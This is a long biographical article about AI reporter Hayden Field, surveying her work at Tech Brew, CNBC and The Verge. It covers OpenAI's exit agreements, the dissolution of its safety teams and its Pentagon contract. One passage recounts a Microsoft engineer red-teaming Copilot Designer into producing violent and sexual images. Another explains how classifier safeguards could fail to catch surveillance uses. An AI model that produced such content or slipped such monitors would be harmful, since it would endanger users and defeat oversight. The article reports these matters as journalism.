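# Hayden Field: a career in AI reporting, from Morning Brew to CNBC and The Verge

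## How did Hayden Field come to specialise in AI?

Hayden Field is an American journalist who reports on artificial intelligence (AI) for The Verge, a US technology news site. She took a degree in journalism and theatre at the University of Georgia, worked for travel, personal-finance and business publications, and then became a reporter at Protocol, a technology news site that launched in early 2020. According to The Org, a directory of company staff, she joined the newsletter publisher Morning Brew in August 2020, the business broadcaster CNBC in April 2023 and The Verge in June 2025. The Verge (2025) appointed her senior AI reporter, to lead coverage of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and rival AI labs (companies that develop the most capable AI models).

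A reporter's beat is the subject they cover continuously. According to Field's biography in the 2026 conference programme of SABEW, the American association of business journalists, she has been "on the AI beat for six years", which puts the start in 2020. AI became her main interest around then, but she still covered other subjects, since Morning Brew hired her that summer to write about all kinds of new technology.

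### Early jobs and a four-day fellowship

Field's first jobs had little to do with technology. *Morning Brew hires Field as tech writer* (Ahmed, 2020) lists internships at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, CNN and the Phi Beta Kappa Society, an academic honour society. Field was also travel editor at The Daily Meal, a food site, and freelanced for the lifestyle site Refinery29. She was a reporter and then lead reporter at the company of Jean Chatzky, a personal-finance journalist. She began covering technology at Entrepreneur, a business magazine, where she was an associate editor and also covered business and investigative features for the digital team.

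While there she took a short course in AI. The National Press Foundation, a non-profit that trains working journalists, chose 20 of them for the course, and its *20 Journalists Chosen for What's Next in Artificial Intelligence Fellowship* lists Field alongside reporters from Politico, Axios and Agence France-Presse. The foundation's news feed dates the announcement to 23 September 2018. The training ran from 28 to 31 October in Washington and covered the basics of how AI works, its effect on jobs and the economy, the ethics of using it, its progress around the world and what might come next. IBM, which sold AI products, supported the programme with a grant. According to Kurz, in *National Press Foundation Announces Four-Day AI Training For Journalists*, the fellowship paid for airfare, hotel and most meals.

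Later notices described the fellowship as a job. Ahmed wrote that Field had "worked as an artificial intelligence reporting fellow". It lasted four days, which is only long enough for an introduction, and some of the other fellows came from city business journals, where AI can only have been an occasional subject. Still, it shows that Field was looking into AI about two years before it became her beat, when the systems that now dominate the news barely existed.

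Protocol was the first employer where Field's work centred on AI. The publication, from the publisher of Politico, focused on the people, power and politics of the technology industry. In her biography on the events site Eventible, Field described the job as covering "tech in all forms, focusing on AI and the industry's shifting power dynamics". Her profile on the portfolio site Authory lists a contract with the magazine MIT Technology Review between Protocol and Morning Brew. According to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, she also freelanced at the time for other outlets, including WIRED UK, Fortune, Digital Trends and OneZero.

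None of these biographies gives Field's own reason for choosing AI. The phrase "shifting power dynamics" recurs in them, from the 2020 Authory profile to the 2026 SABEW programme. It suggests that she was drawn to who gains and loses influence in the industry at least as much as to the technology. This is an inference from how she has presented her work, and she may have had different motives, such as meeting editors' demand for AI stories.

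### Emerging Tech Brew

Morning Brew began in 2015 as a daily email about business. Tyler Denk, then one of its product leads, promised "all of the business news you need in five minutes", in the voice of a smart and sociable friend. In 2019 the company applied the same formula to technology in Emerging Tech Brew, which it later renamed Tech Brew. Hunted Space's *Emerging Tech Brew* dates the newsletter's listing on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, to 16 May of that year.

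MediaPost's *'Morning Brew' Hits 1M Subscribers, Launches Emerging Tech Newsletter* described a Tuesday and Thursday companion to Morning Brew's daily newsletter, with AI, 3D printing and drones among its subjects. Morning Brew first tested it on about 380 people. MediaPost's *'Morning Brew' Launches Retail Newsletter, Plans Future Expansion* reported that it had 50,000 subscribers within a week of its launch and that readers opened more than 44% of the emails. Co-founder Austin Rief wanted to reach business professionals who worked in or were interested in a particular industry, because advertisers would pay to reach a smaller, better-defined audience. Morning Brew's staff wrote the advertisements as blurbs of about 120 words, in a tone similar to the articles.

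The issue of 4 October 2021, *Catching up with an AI ethics pioneer* (Field and McCarthy, 2021), illustrates what this meant for a reporter. It contains two main stories, a round-up of recent pieces on cannabis technology, a statistic, a quotation, a reading tip, some links and three advertisers' messages. Both main stories carry the initials HF. One is an interview with an AI researcher, cut to two answers, with a link to the full text on the website. The other clearly explains new Californian permits for robotaxis. Cruise could run cars with nobody at the wheel at up to 30 miles an hour, Waymo could go up to 65 but needed a safety driver, and neither could charge passengers until a second state agency agreed.

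This kind of work depends much more on choosing and explaining stories than on publishing them first. Emerging Tech Brew also planned its longer pieces around a monthly theme, such as cannabis in September 2021 and infrastructure in October, so its writers moved from one industry to the next. Media Survey, a trade publication, highlighted Emerging Tech Brew's long pieces on smart cities and digital health and its guides to AI, autonomous vehicles, drones and the cloud. Reporters there could pursue a favourite subject but also had to cover others.

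### Language models before ChatGPT

Tech Brew was already covering language models a month before Field arrived. Its *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) introduced readers to OpenAI's new model, which could produce essays and computer code, and reported a developer's test of whether it could pass for human. The model failed because of answers such as "A pencil is heavier than a toaster". AI then competed with the pandemic for coverage, and Tech Brew's *The year in review* (2020) opened with internet infrastructure, remote learning, 3D-printed protective equipment and robots.

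A story from Google changed the subject's standing. On 2 December 2020, after a long disagreement over a research paper, the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. The paper dealt with the risks of large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce more. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed a petition against the dismissal. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead.

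Emerging Tech Brew covered Mitchell's dismissal twice, and the two versions differ. Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) takes under three minutes to read. It summarises three months in a few dated lines and gives a single cause for the dismissal, that Mitchell had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. It also notes that the new head of the restructured ethics work would report to Jeff Dean, the Google executive whose decisions had helped start the dispute.

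Five weeks later, Tech Brew published a feature more than four times as long, *This Powerful AI Technique Led to Clashes at Google and Fierce Debate* (2021). It describes the reasons for the firings as "complex and disputed". The piece starts in 2015, when Mitchell, then at Microsoft, was feeding pictures to a model that described them in words. Given pictures of a huge explosion at an English oil depot, the model described it in delighted terms, because it had been trained mostly on the parties and weddings that people tend to photograph. Mitchell went on to build a career studying how lopsided data leads to bad output.

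The feature then argues that companies were using these models too widely and checking them too little. When researchers asked GPT-3 to finish sentences containing the word "Muslims", it used violent language more than 60% of the time. OpenAI had six people reviewing requests from customers who wanted to use the model more heavily (the newsletter first printed three, the figure the company gave, and later corrected it). Leon Derczynski, a language scientist in Copenhagen, described how hard it was to collect enough Danish text for even a simple model. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the disputed paper, feared that the technology would entrench English as the world's default. The feature also includes supporters, who credited the models with summarising legal jargon and turning plain language into code. Gadi Singer of Intel explained how engineers could shrink a model without losing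 much of what it had learned.

The article wrongly cites models' growth from 110 million parameters to a trillion as evidence that they were taking in more data each year. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and do not measure how much text it was trained on. The rest of the article has aged well. It covered bias, misinformation that is cheap to produce and the cost of ever larger models for business readers 20 months before ChatGPT.

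A very small staff produced features like this, with two names on the October 2021 issue and four on one from July 2022. Field's interview in the October issue covers Mitchell's work after Google. Mitchell had joined Hugging Face, a company of 60 people that offers open-source tools for building language models, to lead its work on data governance. She told Field that she had become good at adding ethics to companies that had started without any, but that this was very challenging and she was increasingly interested in companies with ethical values at their core. People whose writing ended up in a training set, the text from which a model learns, had no means of objecting. Over the next five years, Mitchell wanted to work out how anyone could find such text and remove it from a finished model. Under the existing arrangement, she said, "whoever finds it, owns it", and she hoped this would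 change in that time.

In January 2022 Tech Brew asked seven specialists what the year's biggest advance in AI ethics would be, and what would be the hardest problem. Their answers, published in *Seven AI ethics experts predict 2022's opportunities and challenges for the field* (2022), are mostly about audits and regulation. Deborah Raji, a fellow at Mozilla, wanted outsiders to check AI systems, because policymakers had relied too long on the companies' own idealised accounts. Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute expected audits to become more formal as new laws approached, and worried that the laws would contradict one another. Another specialist pointed to the booming trade in software marketed as able to detect emotions, and called the science behind it mostly debunked. R. David Edelman of MIT made the boldest forecast, that AI ethics would turn into policy in 2022, but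 that did not happen. By December, Stanford's AI institute judged in *Biggest AI Headlines in 2022* (2022) that policy had "inched forward" while generative models took centre stage.

### How narrow the beat was by 2023

Those models are now known as generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known of them, in November 2022, Field did not yet report only on AI. *Halfway* (McCarthy, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022), a half-year review that she wrote with three colleagues that July, shows the range of subjects the newsletter covered. Its monthly themes since January had included digital health, smart cities, batteries and space before June's "The future of AI safety". Two of the six monthly reader favourites were about vertical farming. Another was the newsletter's reporting on workers at Looker, a Google-owned data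 company, who had unknowingly been training their replacements.

Grace Donnelly joined in October 2021 to cover electric vehicles and climate technology, which may have given Field more time for AI, but Field still wrote about other subjects. Of the last ten pieces on Field's Tech Brew contributor page, all from early 2023, five are filed under AI. The others are about Apple's first shops in India, orders for industrial robots, a monthly fall in venture capital, investment in car start-ups and an executive at a company that makes sensors for vehicles. ChatGPT was the biggest story in technology in those months, so the share of her work on other subjects was probably no smaller before then.

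The five AI pieces are about business, a shift from the ethics disputes of 2021. One was about Notion, a maker of productivity software, which had begun testing an AI writing tool the month ChatGPT came out and had two million users on the waiting list. Another profiled Runway, a start-up that automates video editing and had raised $50 million in December at a valuation of $500 million. In a third, Field drew lessons for companies from Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field: private investment may have fallen, but employers wanted people with AI skills. A fourth covered an Accenture survey in which more than 4,700 senior executives in 34 countries were optimistic about generative AI. The fifth was about Spotify's new AI disc jockey, whose synthetic voice the company had modelled on one of its own employees.

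On 14 April, Roush (2023) reported in *CNBC hires Field to cover tech* that CNBC was hiring Field "to cover technology", starting on 24 April.

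## What did Field report on AI at CNBC?

Field worked at CNBC, a business news channel and website, until late May 2025. Best of AI's *CNBC tech reporter Field departs for new opportunity* (2025) called her a tech reporter when she left, but AI had become her subject, and SABEW lists her as CNBC's "AI beat reporter".

After writing mostly explanatory pieces at Morning Brew, Field reported news at CNBC, where almost every story included financial details. In October 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had closed a small advisory team, in an article that NBC DFW reprinted as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. The article also reported that OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and that it expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Local NBC stations brought such articles to a general audience.

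CNBC's AI coverage included scoops, which it published before any other outlet, and confirmations, in which its own reporters found a source or document for news that was already out. A confirmation gives readers a second, independent account, but it matters who published first because that outlet made the discovery. CNBC also wrote up public court filings and resignation posts.

When The Verge hired Field, it highlighted her CNBC reporting on fundraising by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, a federal inquiry into large AI firms, and OpenAI employees' complaints that they could not give their shares to charity. It is safer to credit CNBC's other AI stories from that period to the network than to Field.

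### Chips and regulators

Field reported that Musk's company xAI planned to raise billions of dollars to build a huge computing infrastructure using hardware from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

The Federal Trade Commission, a US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, opened an inquiry, and Field analysed what it meant for companies including OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, called it a "market inquiry" into the investments and partnerships between AI developers and the big cloud providers.

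In June 2024 an anonymous source confirmed to CNBC that the FTC and the Justice Department were about to open antitrust investigations into Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. These were separate from the market inquiry. A market inquiry gathers information about how an industry works, while an antitrust investigation examines whether particular companies have broken the law. CNBC's October article blurred the two by placing Khan's description of the inquiry directly after the news of the investigations.

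### A warning from inside Microsoft

CNBC's clearest scoop on AI came on 6 March 2024, when it reported that Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had written to the FTC and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, a tool that generates images from text. The Associated Press story *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) credited CNBC with reporting the letters first.

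Jones did not help develop the tool. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), he tested it for weaknesses, or red-teamed it, in his spare time. Slashdot's *Microsoft Engineer Warns Company's AI Tool Creates Violent, Sexual Images, Ignores Copyrights* quotes the opening of CNBC's story, which describes him feeling sickened by the results late one night in December. The tool had produced images of teenagers with assault rifles, sexualised women in violent scenes, and monsters alongside terms from the abortion debate. It also put Disney's brand on handguns and vape pens.

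The evidence was unusually good for a whistleblower's story. Jones spoke under his own name and had put his claims in writing to a regulator. CNBC also tried the tool and, as GZERO Media noted, replicated his results, so readers did not have to rely on his word alone.

He also complained about how Microsoft had handled the problem. The company first told him to take it to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powers the tool. In December he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, but reluctantly deleted it after a manager told him that the legal department demanded its removal. He then wrote to US senators and met Senate staff. In his March letters he asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer.

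Microsoft said it appreciated his effort in testing its technology and had recommended its internal reporting channels. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter and declined to say more.

Within two days, CNBC reported that the tool was refusing some of those requests, including "pro choice" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), and warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It still generated images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Blocking particular phrases does little about the fault that worried Jones most, which was that harmless requests could produce harmful content. When he typed only "car accident", the tool sometimes added a sexualised image of a woman. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems, which suggests that Microsoft could have fixed more of them.

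### Exit agreements and share sales at OpenAI

Much of CNBC's AI reporting concerned OpenAI, where relations between staff and management had been tense since November 2023. Fortune (2023) recounted that the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, that month with barely any explanation, then rehired him within days as staff threatened to leave en masse. The Verge did not name that episode among Field's CNBC subjects. CNBC's later coverage of disputes at OpenAI was largely about what employees owned and what they were free to say.

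OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. In May 2024 the news site Vox was the first to report that people who left had to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI, or risk losing equity that had already vested. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the memo that day. CNBC had also seen it, and Quartz took the news from CNBC. It is unclear whether Bloomberg or CNBC reported the memo first.

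OpenAI told CNBC that it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, unless the clause was mutual. That exception may be why Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the wording only now.

Three weeks later CNBC published its own investigation, *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), which draws on an internal document about share sales, Slack messages, exit agreements and conversations with several former employees. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so staff could turn equity into cash only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. OpenAI had held three since 2021.

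The documents showed that former employees got worse terms. They usually sold months after current employees, and in at least two of the tenders they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. Those who had joined competitors went into a third group with separate transactions. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to give all sellers in a tender the same information, which could include unannounced dealings with Microsoft. OpenAI also warned in the exit paperwork that anyone who refused to sign would be shut out of future sales.

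Another clause allowed OpenAI to buy back a former employee's stake at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Staff had told the tax authorities, as required, that the fair market value of their grants was $0, so some asked whether the company could take their stock for nothing.

OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced a repurchase at $0, and that all eligible people had sold at the same price, whatever they had signed. But OpenAI could pay everyone the same price and still make some people sell later and limit them to smaller amounts, and the contract still allowed the steps it said it had never taken. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over buying back their shares. He thought OpenAI was playing hardball but that many other companies did the same.

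In a Slack message, an employee who had just resigned asked Altman how anyone could trust the company to develop powerful AI responsibly when it had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening people who left.

CNBC relied on a single anonymous employee for a smaller story that September. According to Fortune (2024), which credited CNBC, Altman told a staff meeting that there were no current plans to give him a "giant equity stake" in a restructured OpenAI. This may be consistent with reports that the company had considered giving him 7%, since a company can consider something without currently planning to do it, but Fortune thought it contradicted them.

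### Changes to OpenAI's safety teams

A safety team is a group inside an AI lab that studies or reduces the harm its models could do. OpenAI's Superalignment team was one, and it worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Goldman and Kahn (2024) credited the news to Bloomberg in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

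In July, people familiar with the matter confirmed to CNBC that OpenAI had moved Aleksander Madry, who ran its Preparedness team, to a job focused on AI reasoning. Preparedness tracked and tested for catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work. At about the same time, Democratic senators sent Altman a letter about safety, which CNBC saw. They asked how the company was keeping its public commitments and how it checked its own progress.

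The third change came on 23 October, when Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for "AGI Readiness", announced that he was leaving. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. His team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could handle such systems. "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," he wrote, adding that the world wasn't ready either.

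Brundage broke this story himself in a Substack post, including the news that his colleagues would move to other teams. CNBC added a statement from OpenAI and a history of the year's disputes. In the statement, OpenAI praised Brundage and wished him well in independent policy research, but did not explain why his team had to close when he left.

CNBC's headline, "OpenAI disbands another safety team", makes the pattern look simpler than it was. Brundage's group gave policy advice, and Fortune (2024) described it as thinking about how the company and society could prepare for AGI. He also gave reasons for leaving that were not complaints about safety. He wanted to be less biased, thought his research would have more effect from outside, and felt he had done what he came to do. Even so, within six months OpenAI had closed two groups concerned with the long-term risks of AI and moved the head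 of another. In August 2026 it also dissolved Preparedness and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### Former staff in court, and a dispute over charity

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit and sued it in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the federal court in California for permission to file a brief supporting his case. CNBC's report, which NBC San Diego reprinted as *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*, names all twelve, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. They argued through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, that the non-profit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up control of the business.

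The filing was public, and Goldman (2025) reported it for Fortune the same day in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Unlike CNBC's report, Fortune's includes a separate declaration in which Todor Markov, one of the twelve, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov's move to Anthropic, a competitor, is a reason for caution, but he also told Fortune that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

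OpenAI told both outlets that the non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that balances profit with a social purpose. This did not address the former employees' concern about who would be in charge. Under the plan, The Decoder explained, the non-profit would keep shares while the new corporation took full operational control. A judge had already refused in March to halt the change, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, as WYSU (2026) reported.

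Field's story about charitable donations at OpenAI appeared in the same spring, shortly before she left CNBC. AllMind AI's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity* summarizes it and describes staff who had expected a chance to donate after a share sale the previous year and felt the company was "at least a year late". OpenAI had allowed donations in 2021 and 2022 and made at least one exception in 2023. By 2025 investors valued it at $300 billion, which made the potential donations much larger. Giving shares directly avoids capital gains tax, which can increase what a charity receives by up to 40%.

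OpenAI said its unusual structure required tight control over who owned stakes in it. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that closing funding rounds and converting to a for-profit company came first. In a 2024 investigation, CNBC had already found internal messages with warnings that donation rounds were "not guaranteed to happen" and would probably be open only to current employees.

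OpenAI relented that November. Field, by then at The Verge, reported the decision in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025), the memo announcing it came about 18 months after OpenAI first told workers to expect a donation round. Former employees were also included.

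## What has Field reported at The Verge about AI companies, money and government?

Field started at The Verge on 2 June 2025, the day Roush's *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter* (2025) was published. Her beat included the AI labs, Meta and Apple, as well as how people use AI tools, how the tools are changing society and how regulators respond. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, said her "deep sourcing and sharp analysis" would be vital as the site expanded its AI coverage. In several of her longer articles there, Field argues for a conclusion stated in the headline, and the evidence supports some of these conclusions better than others.

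### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

In late February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the US Department of Defense over what the military could do with them. Anthropic would not permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill targets without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for anything legal. When talks broke down on Friday 27 February, it announced that it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a classification it usually keeps for foreign companies. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company said it would sue.

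Late that night Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and provided for "human responsibility for the use of force". According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, the Pentagon had agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's. People in the industry immediately asked why the Pentagon would give OpenAI what it had just punished Anthropic for demanding.

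In *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, published in March, Field reported that the Pentagon had refused to give up collecting and analysing bulk data on Americans, according to a source familiar with its negotiations with AI companies. The source said that every term in OpenAI's deal depended on whether a use was legal, and that the deal differed from Anthropic's proposal largely because of three words, "any lawful use".

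A contract that rules out only illegal surveillance protects people no better than the law does, and US law has allowed a great deal of surveillance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies built mass surveillance programmes that they judged lawful. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Verizon customers' phone records every day and gathering bulk data from companies such as Google and Apple. OpenAI's contract cites some of the same legal authorities, including Executive Order 12333. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, said the NSA uses that order to tap lines outside the US that also carry Americans' messages.

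Field also described how the Pentagon could buy location records from commercial brokers, add social media posts, camera footage and voter registrations, and use AI to build profiles of large numbers of citizens. Each piece of data may be harmless and legal to hold, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with technology that could automatically combine such data into a profile of anyone.

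The weapons clause has a similar weakness. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Field also pointed out that "human responsibility" could mean that someone is held accountable after a strike, whereas Anthropic wanted human oversight before or during the decision. But she also reported that Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable, and that he objected only because current models were not good enough.

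OpenAI had defended the deal on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. OpenAI argued that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Many of these guardrails are technical. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems, including classifiers, which are small models that monitor a larger one and can block what it does. Staff with security clearances oversee the work. OpenAI also said that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, and that later changes in law or policy would not loosen them.

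Field's source thought these safeguards would achieve little. A classifier cannot detect whether a person reviewed a target before a strike, or whether a request to summarise one American's posts is part of a mass programme. OpenAI also could not use one to block something the government had declared legal. Mass surveillance needs so much data that it would almost certainly run in the cloud anyway, and so would much of the analysis that leads up to a strike.

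OpenAI told Field that the Pentagon had not asked for mass surveillance powers and could not use the system on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Field that words like "unconstrained" and "generalized" did not amount to a complete ban and left the company's leaders with options.

On 2 March OpenAI announced a contract amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data, and requires a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the NSA. The ban on using purchased data closes a gap that Field described. OpenAI presented the amendment as making its principles clearer, but the clauses it had published two days earlier did not mention such data. The amendment covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. That April, Field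 recalled in *The vibes are off at OpenAI* that Altman had acknowledged the company came across as "opportunistic and sloppy".

The documents support Field's main finding. OpenAI's extracts let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", name Executive Order 12333 and make the weapons limit depend on existing rules. Jeremy Lewin, an official, also said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI therefore probably did not win a concession that Anthropic could not get.

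Other parts of the story depend on the unnamed source, including the claims that the Pentagon insisted on bulk data, which OpenAI denied, and that other AI companies working with the Pentagon already used the same safeguards. Readers cannot tell whether this person worked for the government, a competitor of OpenAI or neither, which matters in a dispute between competitors. Field's examples of what the Pentagon could legally do are her own reading of the law, and she quotes no lawyer to support them.

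OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so outsiders cannot check its reassurances. For instance, the published clauses give a date for the Pentagon's weapons directive, but none ties the contract to surveillance law as it stood when OpenAI signed.

"Caved" is the least well supported word in the article. It implies that OpenAI gave up something it had demanded, but Field gives much more evidence about the terms OpenAI accepted than about its original demands. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, used the same word on X, but he was telling employees what to assume and did not claim to know what had happened.

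Field followed the dispute into the spring. Anthropic sued and won a temporary injunction against the ban. On 17 April Amodei met senior officials at the White House. Field suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, could repair relations. She credited Axios with the news that the meeting was planned.

### Meta's super PAC

Six months before the Pentagon story, Field and her colleague Tina Nguyen examined how an AI company could influence the politicians who regulate it. *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* (2025) covered a new committee in California that could raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it did not coordinate with candidates. Meta had confirmed its plans on 26 August, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta to back pro-AI candidates in California* (2025), so the Verge article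 analyzed news that was already public.

Meta set up a super PAC that only it would fund. Several large AI investors had joined a different one, Leading the Future, which planned to raise more than $100 million. The law professor Rick Hasen told The Verge that because Mark Zuckerberg has complete control of Meta, he could spend the company's money on his own political choices. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a non-profit critical of large technology companies, said a legislator would worry about hundreds of millions of dollars going to support their opponent, not about advertising in favour of Facebook. California's legislature was then finishing its session and had before it a bill that would require AI companies to publish and follow their safety protocols.

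The article supports its account of Zuckerberg's power well, but its headline goes further than the evidence. The committee was not yet running, and the claim that it would attack politicians who favoured Meta's competitors was a prediction. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, offered only hypotheses about why Meta was acting alone. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that Meta had put $65 million into this committee and a second one by February 2026. The stated aim was to elect state candidates who supported the AI and technology industry, and electing them would help Meta's rivals too.

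### The people who train the models

*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), published on 15 December, covers companies that were already making money from AI. It explains why AI labs were hiring lawyers, doctors and consultants by the thousand to produce training data.

Contractors rated early chatbots' answers, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and developers used its predictions to reward the chatbots. This taught the chatbots to please people, sometimes through flattery. A newer method works better for mathematics and code, where a computer can check whether an answer is right, but no such check exists for a legal brief. The labs therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer contains.

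*Feeding the machine* gives an example from a medical test that OpenAI released. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, the model's answer is graded on 19 criteria, with credit for advice such as checking for a pulse and finding a defibrillator. The whole test has nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write these lists of criteria, called rubrics, said that a single one could easily take ten hours.

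Mercor, one of the suppliers, began in 2023 as an automated staffing agency. By September 2025 its annualised revenue had reached $500 million, and investors later valued it at $10 billion, which made its three 22-year-old founders billionaires. The business is risky because a few labs buy most of the data. Appen, an earlier leader that got 80% of its revenue from five clients, had lost 97% of its market value since 2020.

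The article also makes a wider argument about whether AI is close to general intelligence. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that if it were, labs should need less human data as their models improved. Instead, they were buying more. This is a useful test but not a conclusive one, since a lab with plenty of money may buy more data simply because it still helps. The estimate that labs spent over $10 billion a year on data is also rough. It came from investors and people in the industry, because no good statistics existed.

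In October 2026 Field said, correctly, that The Verge had won an Online Journalism Award for its AI reporting, though she was not the main author of the winning work. McGregor (2026), in *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards*, names the entry as "The Invisible Labor of AI", which tied with Hearst Connecticut Media Group's reporting on teenagers and chatbot relationships in the category for medium-sized newsrooms. The entry was two stories about Mercor by Josh Dzieza, and Online News Association's *The invisible labor of AI* credits Field as co-reporter of one. Its description of that story fits *Feeding the machine*, though it wrongly gives the $10 billion that all labs were spending as the cost of Mercor's services. The other story was apparently Dzieza's feature on the white-collar workers themselves.

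### The end of cheap AI

In April 2026 Anthropic began charging subscribers extra to use Claude with OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (software that carries out tasks in many steps). In *You're about to feel the AI money squeeze*, Field (2026) treated this as a sign that AI companies could no longer afford to offer so much for little or nothing.

AI companies charge businesses by the token, a unit of text about four characters long. Agents use far more tokens than simple chatbots because they try different approaches and check their work out of the user's sight. Will Sommer, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Field that AI companies probably earned a reasonable margin on each token if they counted only infrastructure and electricity, but that the cost of training the next model and building more data centres eliminated that margin.

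Sommer expected investment in AI data centres to reach about $6.3 trillion between 2024 and 2029. A return below 7% would force investors to write down the value of what they had built. He calculated that a 7% return would require large AI companies to bring in nearly $7 trillion in revenue over the period, and close to $2 trillion a year by the end of it.

He also estimated that they would have to process 10 sextillion tokens a year, at least 50,000 times the current number. The article doesn't explain this figure enough. Spread over that many tokens, $2 trillion is about two hundredths of a cent per million. A week earlier, Field had reported that Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for its new Opus 4.7 model, thousands of times as much. Sommer's token estimate therefore makes sense only if prices collapse, yet Field describes customers whose bills are rising. The revenue target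 doesn't depend on that estimate and is the stronger part of the argument.

The article's best evidence comes from Field's interviews with those customers. David DeSanto, head of the software company Anaconda, had just spent five weeks visiting clients and said everyone he spoke to faced higher bills or tighter limits. Eve, which sells software to lawyers, was using 100 times as many tokens as a year before. It kept the expensive reasoning models for 25–30% of its work and used cheaper ones for the rest. Sommer predicted that no more than two large providers would survive in any regional market. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, was more hopeful because he thought the market was large.

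OpenAI also worried about how easily customers could switch. On 13 April Field published a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that customers who bought several products would make the company "harder to replace". Field credited CNBC with reporting the memo first but printed the full text. Dresser also accused Anthropic of overstating its annualised revenue by roughly $8 billion by counting money it shares with Amazon and Google. Field attributed the accusation to the memo but included no reply from Anthropic.

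### Musk v. Altman

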